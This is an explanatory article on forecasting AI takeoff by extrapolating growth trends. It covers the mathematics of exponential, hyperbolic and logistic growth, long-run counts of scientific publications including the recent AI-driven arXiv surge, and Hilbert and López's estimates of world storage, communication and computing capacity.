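# Extrapolating growth in science, computing and software to forecast AI takeoff

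## The forecasting argument and the arithmetic of growth

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Many forecasts of a rapid takeoff start from quantities that have grown by a fairly steady percentage for decades, such as the number of scientific papers, the amount of stored data, the computing power that a dollar buys, the amount of software and the efficiency of algorithms. Forecasters extend these trends and work out what they would mean for AI. Some use them to predict when AI will reach human level, and others to predict how fast AI will advance afterwards. The two predictions need different evidence.

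### When, and how fast

Predicted dates for human-level AI are usually called "timelines". LessWrong's *AI Timelines*, a reference page on a web forum that hosts much of this debate, distinguishes them from takeoff speed, the speed of AI progress once human-level AI exists. For example, human-level AI could arrive in two years and then improve gradually for decades, or arrive in 2060 and far surpass humans within months.

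Forecast dates vary widely with the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Some forecasters now expect much shorter timelines. In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

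Definitions of takeoff speed also vary. Tom Davidson, in his takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate was three years. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a later point, measuring the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson guessed that this would take less than a year.

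When human-level AI arrives and how fast takeoff goes are separate questions, but their answers tend to move together. In Davidson's model, if human-level AI takes less computing power than expected, it comes sooner and takeoff is also shorter, because developers need less additional computing power and can get much of it by spending more. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also covers both questions, with separate forecasts for milestones such as the full automation of coding and superintelligence.

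### Good's feedback idea and the four premises

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea behind takeoff in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

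That argument has no growth rate in it and no date. To get from a chart to a takeoff, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. A measured quantity has grown at a steady rate.
2. It will go on growing at that rate.
3. Its growth drives AI capability.
4. Growing AI capability feeds back into research and raises the growth rate itself.

Many popular versions of the argument stop at premise 2 or 3. Someone who extends Ray Kurzweil's curve of computing power per dollar until it meets an estimate for the human brain uses the first three premises to get a date. Those premises don't imply that progress will be any faster after that date. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this point with a savings account in a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. At 1% interest, the balance grows exponentially, but the saver never has a "wealth explosion". Felten thinks a higher rate need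 not change this, because computing power has improved some ten-billion-fold and its effect on society has still been gradual.

Premises 2 and 4 are also in tension, because if feedback raises the growth rate, the old rate does not continue. They are consistent only in sequence, with steady growth until AI does a large part of the research and a rising growth rate after that. Good's feedback could begin even after decades of uneven progress, so a forecaster who gives up premise 1 can no longer date the takeoff but may still have reason to expect one.

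Whether premise 3 holds can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Felten points out that chess programs improved almost linearly for more than 30 years in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, while their computing power grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, so that the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows barely faster than linearly and there is no explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) responds to this kind of reading by noting that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. The same chess programs have therefore improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously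 the right one for intelligence, so the claim that capability "grows exponentially" is hard to interpret without a stated unit.

Premise 4 now has some direct evidence. Four researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, they concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by scores on well-specified tests, and that most of the speedup came from using AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important data, and one sceptic of intelligence explosions objected that the report "is missing too much". Even if the estimate is right, the doubling could be a one-time increase to a faster steady rate, whereas the strong form of premise 4 requires the rate to keep rising.

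### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size:

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x(t) = x₀e^(kt)

On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, this is a straight line with slope set by k. A steady growth rate and a fixed doubling time are two descriptions of that one slope. For annual growth g, the continuous rate is k = ln(1 + g), and

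doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

A quantity that grows 58% a year doubles about every 1.5 years, which is ln 2 (0.693) divided by ln 1.58 (0.457). This matches the popular version of Moore's law, that computers double in speed and capacity every 18 months. Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, calculates that fifty years at that pace makes 33 doublings. The table gives the doubling times for two slower rates.

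| Annual growth | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years | Latest year's share of the all-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 1.5 years | 9,400-fold | 37% |
| 23% | 3.3 years | 63-fold | 19% |
| 4.1% | 17 years | 2.2-fold | 4% |

For small growth rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. This gives 70 years for 1% and 23 years for 3%, both correct, but 1.2 years for 58%, which is too short.

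### What exactly is growing

The last column of the table concerns stocks and flows. A flow is the amount added in a period, such as the papers published in a year, and a stock is the total so far, such as all papers ever published. If a flow has always grown at a yearly rate g, the stock also grows at g, and the latest year's flow makes up g/(1 + g) of the stock.

When growth in annual output slows, the stock keeps growing faster than output for a while. Suppose the number of papers published each year had grown by 4.1% a year and then stayed constant. The stock of papers would still grow by 3.9% in the first flat year and by 2.8% after ten flat years, so the halt would be hard to see on a chart of the stock for years. If output had been growing by 58% a year, the halt would show immediately, because the stock's growth would drop to 37% in the first flat year. Some stocks also lose old items.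 Computing capacity in use, for example, is less than the total ever built because owners scrap machines.

Price-performance, the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, is also distinct from total computing power, which is price-performance multiplied by the dollars spent. The total can grow quickly even when chips improve slowly. If operations per dollar rose 30% a year and spending doubled every year, the total would grow 2.6-fold a year, and on a logarithmic scale nearly three-quarters of that growth would come from spending.

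Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy adds a third factor, the quality of the algorithms. "Effective compute" in the largest training run is software quality times operations per dollar times dollars. Their continuous growth rates add up, so a slowdown in any one of them slows the total. In a simplified version of the model, in which AI doesn't help with research, effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year. Growth then slows to about 2.5-fold a year, because the largest run can no longer take a rising share of the world's AI chips.

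### Hyperbolic growth

Premise 4 describes a quantity whose percentage growth rate rises as the quantity does. The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = kx^a, with a greater than 1

The percentage growth rate is now kx^(a−1), which rises as x grows. If the rate starts at g₀, x reaches infinity after a finite time, 1/((a − 1)g₀). With a = 2 and a starting rate of 10% a year, that takes ten years. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and infinitely many doublings happen before year ten. On a logarithmic chart, the curve bends upward towards a vertical line at year ten, the point mathematicians call a singularity.

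In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. That date has passed. The data stopped following the curve around 1970, according to Sandberg (2009) in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

The failure does not rule out accelerating growth. When Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially, the AI researcher Paul Christiano commented that the population growth rate had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. But growth can accelerate without following a hyperbola. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg surveys, found that a few exponential phases, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years, fit two million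 years of world output better than a hyperbola did. In his model, the growth rate stays constant for long stretches and then jumps, so the model is a poor guide to when the next jump will come.

The claim in this debate is that a hyperbola could describe part of the path better than an exponential does, until some limit takes over. Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity. Some curves fall between the two, such as Ord's example dx/dt = x log x, which overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date. If dx/dt = f(x), each small gain dx takes a time dx/f(x), and a singularity occurs only if the sum of those times stays finite as x goes to infinity. A run of rising growth rates is therefore weak evidence for a singularity, since monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on, never produces one.

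It is hard even to tell acceleration from steady growth. Li and colleagues treat research as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random, and ask how many an observer must see to decide whether the pace is constant or rising. By their formula, the observer needs roughly 28 improvements for a 5% error rate if each one speeds up the arrival of later ones by 4%, and about 69 if the speed-up is 1%. This observer knows the starting pace and the size of the possible speed-up in advance and sees every improvement as it arrives, advantages that no real observer has.

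### Logistic growth

The opposite departure from a straight line is a ceiling. Logistic growth follows

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), with the solution x(t) = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling and m is the midpoint, the time when x reaches half of L. While x is small compared with L, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. On a logarithmic chart, the curve starts as an almost straight line, then bends and flattens.

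The next table compares an exponential that starts at 1 with a logistic curve that has the same initial growth rate and a ceiling of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. The logistic curve reaches its midpoint at the exponential's twentieth doubling.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | Logistic | Exponential divided by logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 1.001 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,775 | 1.03 |
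| 18 | 262,144 | 209,715 | 1.25 |
| 20 (midpoint) | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 2 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 1.02 million | 33 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.05 million | 1,025 |

For the first fifteen doublings, the curves stay within about 3% of each other, a gap too small to detect given ordinary measurement error. Ten doublings after the midpoint, they differ a thousandfold. Those last ten doublings take 15 years at 58% annual growth and more than 170 years at 4.1%.

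Better early data would not necessarily reveal where growth will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential up to half of their ceiling and slow only after that. Such curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at first, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from the early part could not distinguish them. Early data determine the growth rate but barely constrain the ceiling.

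This is a problem for confident sceptics as much as for confident extrapolators. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the day of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Oil forecasters have made the same mistake with real data. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising.

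## Growth in scientific publications

The count of scientific papers is one of the longest series available to forecasters, since the first journals date from 1665. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made the series famous. He concluded from it that science had grown exponentially for almost three centuries and would soon have to level off. Writers on accelerating progress have focused mostly on the exponential growth.

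### Price's law and its ceiling

In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, Price (1951) counted the entries from 1900 on in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarises physics papers. The running total doubled every ten or eleven years between the world wars. He also counted papers on determinants and matrices, a narrow topic in mathematics. Starting from a single paper in 1760, that total doubled every 11.8 years until about 1880, then grew linearly. Price suggested that an expanding field attracts new workers in proportion to the activity already there, until the research front moves elsewhere.

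Ten years later he applied the idea to science as a whole. According to *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), he found that the number of journals doubled every 15 years, or grew tenfold every half-century, and called this the "law of exponential increase". His chart counted journals founded, according to Goodstein's *The Big Crunch* (1994), so the total included journals that had stopped publishing.

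Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, tried to derive the growth rate from citations. The average paper receives about one citation a year, and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones, so a stock of 1,200 papers goes with about 100 new papers a year, or growth of roughly 8%. But every citation received is also a reference given, so in any literature the citations per existing paper must equal the references per new paper multiplied by the growth rate. Price's figures are consistent with this relation, but they don't explain why scientists write new papers at that pace.

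Price was sure the pace could not last. In his 1963 book, quoted in Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he calculated that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield, in their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, stress that he cared more about the curve's logistic shape than its exponential start. By 1965, growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950. Price estimated that year that the passage from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, so growth in those countries would break down 30 to 45 years after 1950. But he added that developing countries might keep the world total on its old course.

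Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, whose abstract Digital Scholarship reproduces, found that world scientific output was still growing exponentially. But something like Price's ceiling did appear in the United States, his leading country. Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* counted doctorates and found that American numbers grew exponentially until 1971 and then began to level off, while China's growth kept the combined total rising. A series can stay exponential for a long time as new countries take over from saturated ones, but the number of new countries is limited.

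Publication growth is less regular in single fields than in science as a whole. *Revisiting De Solla Price* (Teli and Dutta, 2020) collected 198 studies of the literature of particular subjects. About 35% of the growth patterns were exponential, 31% followed no definite formula, 15% were logistic and 9% were linear. Teli and Dutta count both the exponential and logistic cases as support for Price, because a logistic curve begins exponentially. Almost any young field would count as support by that standard.

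### Later measurements

Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, measured growth in two ways and got very different results. They counted the 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a selective database of scientific literature, and found that annual output grew by 2.96% a year, doubling every 23.7 years. To reach further back, they took the 756 million references in those publications and counted them by the year the cited work was published. They fitted a segmented regression, which joins straight lines on a logarithmic chart and estimates the years in which the slope changes. This count of references grew by 0.45% a year until about 1753, by 2.35% a year from then until 1926, and by 8.13% a year from then until 2000.

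Bornmann and Mutz warn that the references overstate the growth of science, so a growth rate that more than triples from one phase to the next is weaker evidence of superexponential growth than it seems. Scientists cite old papers less than recent ones, so the number of references falls faster than the number of papers as one goes back in time. If the number of papers grew by 3% a year, and papers received 5% fewer citations for each extra year of age, the references would show growth of about 8% a year.

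In *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), a follow-up with the same main title, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz avoided the problem by counting publications directly. They combined four databases, all running to 2018: Dimensions from 1670, Microsoft Academic from 1805, Scopus from 1866 and the Web of Science from 1905. They filled gaps in the early years with statistical estimates and modelled the cumulative number of publications. A single exponential gave growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years.

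Bornmann and colleagues compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so a lower score is better. A single exponential scored 2,019 and a single logistic curve 2,206. Five exponential segments had the best score, −549.89, but four scored almost the same, at −549.85. The table shows the four historical phases they describe, and its last column extends each phase's growth rate over 50 years.

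| Period | Annual growth of the cumulative total | Doubling time | Growth over 50 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | 4.1-fold |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | 15-fold |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | 6.4-fold |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | 12-fold |
| Whole series, one rate | 4.10% | 17.3 years | 7.5-fold |

The growth rates rise, fall and rise again, without the steep acceleration seen in the cited references. So the literature as a whole grew roughly exponentially for more than three centuries, but premise 1, that the growth rate is steady, holds only within each phase.

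A forecaster in 1881 who extended the growth rate since 1815 would have overestimated the total for 1952 about 3.5-fold. One who extended the 1881–1952 rate from 1952 would have underestimated the total for 2018 by a factor of 2.3. Bornmann and colleagues connect the growth phases with industrialisation, depressions and the world wars, but they did not test those explanations, and the turning points became visible only afterwards. The logistic curve's poor score shows only that one S-curve does not fit the whole period so far, so growth could still reach a ceiling in the future.

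### Why the rates disagree

Bornmann and colleagues attribute the gap between 2.96% and 4.10% to the longer period they covered. The change from annual to cumulative counts also contributes to the gap. If annual output had grown by 5.08% a year for a long time and then by 2.96% from 1980 on, the cumulative total would still have grown by an average of 4.1% a year between 1980 and 2012, because cumulative growth responds slowly to changes in annual growth. Price liked cumulative totals because they smooth the data, but smoothing also makes a close fit weaker evidence for the fitted curve.

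Databases can also grow without any growth in science. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study by Carolin Michels and Ulrich Schmoch, who found that the number of articles in the Web of Science rose by 34% between 2000 and 2008, but by only 17% when they excluded the effect of the database's broader coverage of journals. These figures imply doubling times of 19 and 35 years, respectively.

The other databases have broader and less clearly defined coverage. Dimensions tries to include as many publications as possible. Microsoft Academic found its records with a search engine, a method that favours work publishers have put online. Of its 212 million records, 77 million had no document type. Depending on the source they choose, forecasters can find support for almost any doubling time between 14 and 24 years.

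### What a paper count measures

Price warned in 1951 that measuring such growth is easier than knowing what one has measured. One difficulty is that papers vary in quality. In *Re: Why growth may stay slow*, a contribution to an online debate about future growth, Hanson (1998) quotes Price's later view that the doubling time depends on the standard for inclusion. It is about 10 years for everything that meets a minimal definition of science, 15 for a stricter selection and about 20 for work of very high quality. Over a century, the number of papers would therefore grow about 1,000-fold under the minimal definition, about 100-fold under the stricter one and 32-fold for the best work.

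Paper counts also largely reflect the number of scientists. Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière followed more than 40,000 scientists whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. After adjustment for co-authorship, early-career publication rates had not risen overall and had mostly fallen. The growth in papers therefore came mainly from growth in the number of researchers, so it is a better measure of research effort than of the knowledge produced. Whether each researcher still contributes as much is a separate dispute. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argue that research productivity has fallen.

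Price himself doubted that knowledge grows in proportion to papers. In 1965 he conjectured that an author finds going from one paper to two about as hard as going from 100 to 200, and that the logarithm of paper counts might be a better measure of a field's stature. On that scale, exponential growth in papers is only linear growth in science. Price had no independent measure of knowledge to test this, and people who assume that twice as many papers contain twice as much knowledge don't have one either.

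In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure one kind of value directly, in a *Nature* article on whether papers and patents still disrupt earlier work. Their measure, the CD index, depends on what later authors cite:

CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its references. If the three numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the index is 0.4. An index near 1 suggests that the paper has displaced its predecessors, and an index near −1 that it has consolidated them. Across about 45 million papers, the average index five years after publication fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. Among 3.9 million patents, it fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, however,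 so the average fell largely because the number of less disruptive works grew.

Critics have disputed the method. Vincent Holst and colleagues showed in 2024 that a work with no recorded references gets a score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most of these works do have references that are missing from the database, and such works make up a larger share of older records. Holst and colleagues attribute the reported decline to that shrinking share. Alexander Petersen and colleagues objected that reference lists have grown longer, so later papers that cite a work are more likely to cite its predecessors too, which lowers the index even if science has not changed. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a substantial decline remains when they exclude the works without references. The size of the decline is too uncertain to use the index to convert a number of papers into an amount of progress.

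### Papers as evidence of accelerating progress

Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of extrapolating technology trends, supports his case in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) with charts of nanotechnology patents and science citations as well as computing power. His answer to ceilings like Price's is that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over and continues the exponential growth.

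Gastfriend's essay relies more heavily on publications. It appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and starts from Price's remark that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now. Gastfriend assumes that scientists get their doctorates at 27 and die at 80, and arrives at 90% for 2012. Steady exponential growth keeps this share constant, so a high share doesn't show that the present is exceptional. If the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 53 years after the doctorate, 91% of all scientists up to any date are alive at that date, whether it is 1800 or 2000.

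Gastfriend reports that the number of papers doubles every nine years. That rate is based on cited references, and Bornmann and Mutz had called it too high. Their direct count gave a doubling time of 24 years. In Gastfriend's own data since 1961, doctorates double every 18 years and patents every 19, slower than Price's 15. These two series support continued exponential growth but give no reason to expect the growth rate to rise.

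He also considers the objection that standards have fallen. He replies that if papers doubled seven times in the twentieth century while the share of replicable findings halved, six doublings of sound work remain. This is a good answer if the decline was a single halving, but if the average paper keeps losing value, total value grows more slowly than the number of papers. If the average fell by 3% a year, 4.1% annual growth in papers would become 1% annual growth in value.

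### Language models and the surge since 2024

Individual authors' output barely changed for a century but now seems to be rising. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect the use of language models, they trained a detector on older abstracts and on versions rewritten by a model. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the date of adoption and compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged papers. After adoption, output was 36% higher on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% higher on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% higher on SSRN (social science and law). By group, the increase ranged from 23.7% among arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries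 to 89.3% among bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably gain most from help with English.

These figures don't prove that the models caused the increase. Authors are more likely to have an abstract flagged for the first time during a busy period, and Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity. On the other hand, their data end before the release of models that can do much more of the research.

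They also found that more complex writing, traditionally a sign of quality, went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Polished prose used to take effort, so readers could treat it as rough evidence of care.

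Submissions to arXiv have since surged. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026, and names AI tools as one of the causes. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum*, a Polish news report, gives 26,646 for September 2025. Submissions grew just under 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, 30% the next year and 51% the year after. In October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two papers a month but still received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

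The surge varies by field. The Russian news outlet The Insider reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years, which partly reflects the growth of the field itself. In theoretical high-energy physics, January submissions rose 13%, from 544 in 2025 to 617 in 2026, according to the physicist Peter Woit's *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026). Woit at first thought that numbers had almost doubled, because his search had sorted papers by their latest revision instead of their original submission date.

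AI is now inflating the publication counts that people once used to forecast AI. A curve fitted to arXiv submissions up to 2026 will show a growth rate that rises from year to year, as premise 4 predicts. But some of that rise comes from AI making papers easier to write, which can happen without faster discovery. Some of it may well be real progress, since RMF24 also describes AI-written papers that correctly solve long-open mathematical problems, even if mathematicians such as Kevin Buzzard find many of them hard to learn from. The two effects can't be separated by counting papers. Counts from before 2023 are therefore a safer basis for projecting scientific growth, and evidence that AI speeds up research has to come from measuring the research itself.

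## Hilbert and López's measures of information storage, communication and computation

Paper counts cover one kind of information and give every paper the same weight. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert, an economist, and Priscila López, a telecommunications engineer, tried to measure how much information the world's devices could store, transmit and process. They covered 60 technologies, 21 analogue and 39 digital, from 1986 to 2007. AI forecasters took an interest in their computing figures. Naik (2014), for example, used them in notes on the world's computing power, written for MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI.

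### How Hilbert and López counted

For each technology, Hilbert and López estimated the number of devices in use and multiplied it by how much one device could store, transmit or compute. Because old devices stay in use for years, they accounted for differences in performance between each year's models. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, such as sales statistics and product specifications, and interpolated to fill gaps. For countries without data, they used one typical profile for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and another for the rest of the world.

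Hilbert and López measure storage and computation as installed capacity, as if every disk and tape were full and every computer ran all the time. For communication, they count only what people actually sent or received over a considerable distance. They chose these measures partly because of the statistics available, as López and Hilbert (2012) explain in *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*.

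Hilbert and López count every copy in full, so a film on a million DVDs counts a million times. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (2012), they compare this approach with that of a Berkeley study that tried to count only original information. The Berkeley study estimated 2 to 3 exabytes for 1999, while Hilbert and López put the world's storage capacity in 2000 at about 54 exabytes. An exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes.

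Measuring storage and communication takes one more step, because the same disk can hold more information if software compresses the data. The mathematician Claude Shannon defined a bit as the amount of information that halves the receiver's uncertainty. Predictable data, such as a video frame identical to the one before, reduce no uncertainty, so compression can remove them. Hilbert and López therefore converted all data to "optimally compressed" bytes, the size the data would have with the best compression methods of 2007.

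Hilbert and López illustrate this with one megabyte of disk space used for video. The best compression method of 2007 shrank video 60-fold. Video was not compressed in 1986, so the disk held one-sixtieth of an optimally compressed megabyte. Typical software shrank video 20-fold in 1993 and 27-fold in 2000, which raised the figure to 0.33 and 0.45 megabytes. In 2007 the disk held a full optimally compressed megabyte. By this measure, the capacity of the same hardware grew 21.5% a year for 21 years.

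Hilbert and López measured computation in instructions per second, mainly because most statistics from the 1980s and 1990s used that unit. Better algorithms let a computer do more with the same number of instructions, but nobody records which algorithms the world's computers run and how often. The computation series therefore covers only hardware, and Hilbert and López consider it less solid than their storage and communication series.

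### Totals and growth rates

Hilbert and López estimated that in 2007 humanity could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes and carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second on general-purpose computers, and that it communicated almost 2 × 10²¹ bytes. The table compares these totals with those for 1986.

| World capacity | 1986 | 2007 | Annual growth, world total | Annual growth, per person | Doubling time, per person |
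|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 2.6 exabytes | 295 exabytes | 25% | 23% | 40 months |
| Broadcasting | 432 exabytes a year | 1,900 exabytes a year | 7% | 6% | 12.3 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 0.28 exabytes a year | 65 exabytes a year | 30% | 28% | 34 months |
| General-purpose computing | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61% | 58% | 18 months |
| Application-specific computing (sample) | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 86% | 83% | 14 months |

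The best-known growth rates, 58%, 28%, 23% and 6%, are per person. The study's abstract lists them beside world totals without identifying them as per-person rates, and USC's press release, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), applies the 58% to "worldwide computing capacity". World totals grew faster because the population grew too. Hilbert and López's revised data of 2012 lower the growth rate of the world total for telecommunication to 28%, so the literature uses 28% for both the original per-person rate and the revised total rate.

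The 58% also applies to only a small part of the world's computing. Hilbert and López call a computer general-purpose if its user decides what it does, which includes personal computers, servers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators. Pocket calculators made up 41% of general-purpose capacity in 1986. Application-specific chips do fixed jobs inside other machines. The study's sample of these chips covers signal processors, microcontrollers and graphics processors, and graphics processors supplied 97% of the sample's capacity by 2007. General-purpose computers' share of all the computing in the study fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007.

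Growth was less steady than the averages suggest. *How much of the global information and communication explosion* (Hilbert, 2014) gives growth rates for three seven-year periods. The world total for general-purpose computing grew by 47% a year, then 82%, then 56%. Extrapolating the 82% rate from 2000 would have overestimated the 2007 total threefold. Annual growth rose from 8% to 25% to 56% in telecommunication, and from 70% to 87% to 101% in application-specific computing. Only broadcasting grew at a nearly constant rate, between 7% and 7.5%.

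Hilbert and López estimated storage and communication only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007 because data on compression were so scarce. They regard the three growth periods between those years as the minimum for recognising the shape of a curve.

### More devices, better hardware and better compression

Hilbert also split the growth into its components. Total capacity is the number of devices times the average hardware capacity per device times the effect of compression, so the growth factors multiply. For storage, the product is 1.046 × 1.080 × 1.110, or about 1.25. The last column below shows the contribution of additional devices on a logarithmic scale.

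| World total, 1986–2007 | Number of devices | Hardware per device | Compression | Total annual growth | Share due to more devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 4.6% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 20% |
| Broadcasting | 3.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 50% |
| Two-way telecommunication | 8.1% | 7.1% | 10.4% | 27.9% | 32% |
| General-purpose computing | 8% | 49% | not counted | 61% | 16% |
| Application-specific computing | 14% | 63% | not counted | 86% | 21% |

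Most of the growth in computing came from better hardware. Hilbert's table shows that the numbers of devices grew by only 8% and 14%, although a passage in his article presents the 61% and 86% as growth in the number of computers.

In storage, compression contributed the most. Without it, capacity would have grown about 13% a year and doubled every 5.7 years instead of every three. Hilbert and López have good reason to include it, since they want to know how much information people can keep, whatever the hardware. But much of the growth from compression came from a one-time switch from analogue video cassettes to compressed digital files. Between 2000 and 2007, compression added 38% a year while hardware capacity per device fell by 7% a year, because the cassettes being replaced hold a great deal of uncompressed data. Digital devices held 25% of stored information in 2000 and 94% in 2007,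 so little analogue storage remained to convert. Among digital devices alone, hardware improved by 24% a year and compression added 9%.

The number of storage devices per person levelled off at 22 to 23 around 2000, but total storage kept growing by 28% a year. Similarly, the world's output of papers kept growing after American science saturated.

### Capacity is not use, knowledge or intelligence

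People use only a fraction of installed computing capacity. Hilbert and López multiplied capacity by the hours that people spend at their machines and found that actual use was 6% to 9% of the maximum. Even this is too high, because a computer rarely runs at full load while someone sits at it. Similarly, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that 10 to 30% of China's installed AI chips are working at any moment, but notes that this share is contested.

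Stored bytes are also a poor measure of knowledge. Hilbert and López calculate that a minute of television contains as much information as roughly 12 million words, so their totals mostly reflect the amount of video. Information on paper grew from 8.7 to 19.4 petabytes (thousandths of an exabyte) over the 21 years, or 3.9% a year. That is close to the 4.1% long-run growth of scientific publications and far below the 25% growth of storage as a whole. More information also doesn't mean that people consume more of it. Roger Bohn, who studies technology management at the University of California, San Diego, points out in Science News' *The numbers prove it* that people still have the same brains and eyes to take it in.

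Hilbert and López's comparison of the world's computers with a human brain attracted more attention. They assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections and at most 1,000 impulses per second, which gives 10¹⁷ impulses per second. They call this the "same ballpark" as the 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second of all general-purpose computers in 2007, though the computers' figure is 64 times as large. Their web page gives 1999 as the year the computers matched one brain.

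Hilbert said in Scientific American's *Down in the Data Dumps* that computers could match all human brains combined by the end of the century, but his own growth rate implies 2047. In 2007, computers could carry out about 10⁹ instructions per second for each person, a hundred-millionth of the number of nerve impulses in one brain per second. Growth of 58% a year per person would close that gap in 40 years.

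Reaching that point would not show that computers are as intelligent as people, and Hilbert rejected that reading in the same interview. An instruction and a nerve impulse are different events, and the 10¹⁷ figure assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate. The number of impulses is also a poor measure of how much thinking a person does. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the information rate of human behaviour at only about 10 bits per second.

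### Storage after 2007

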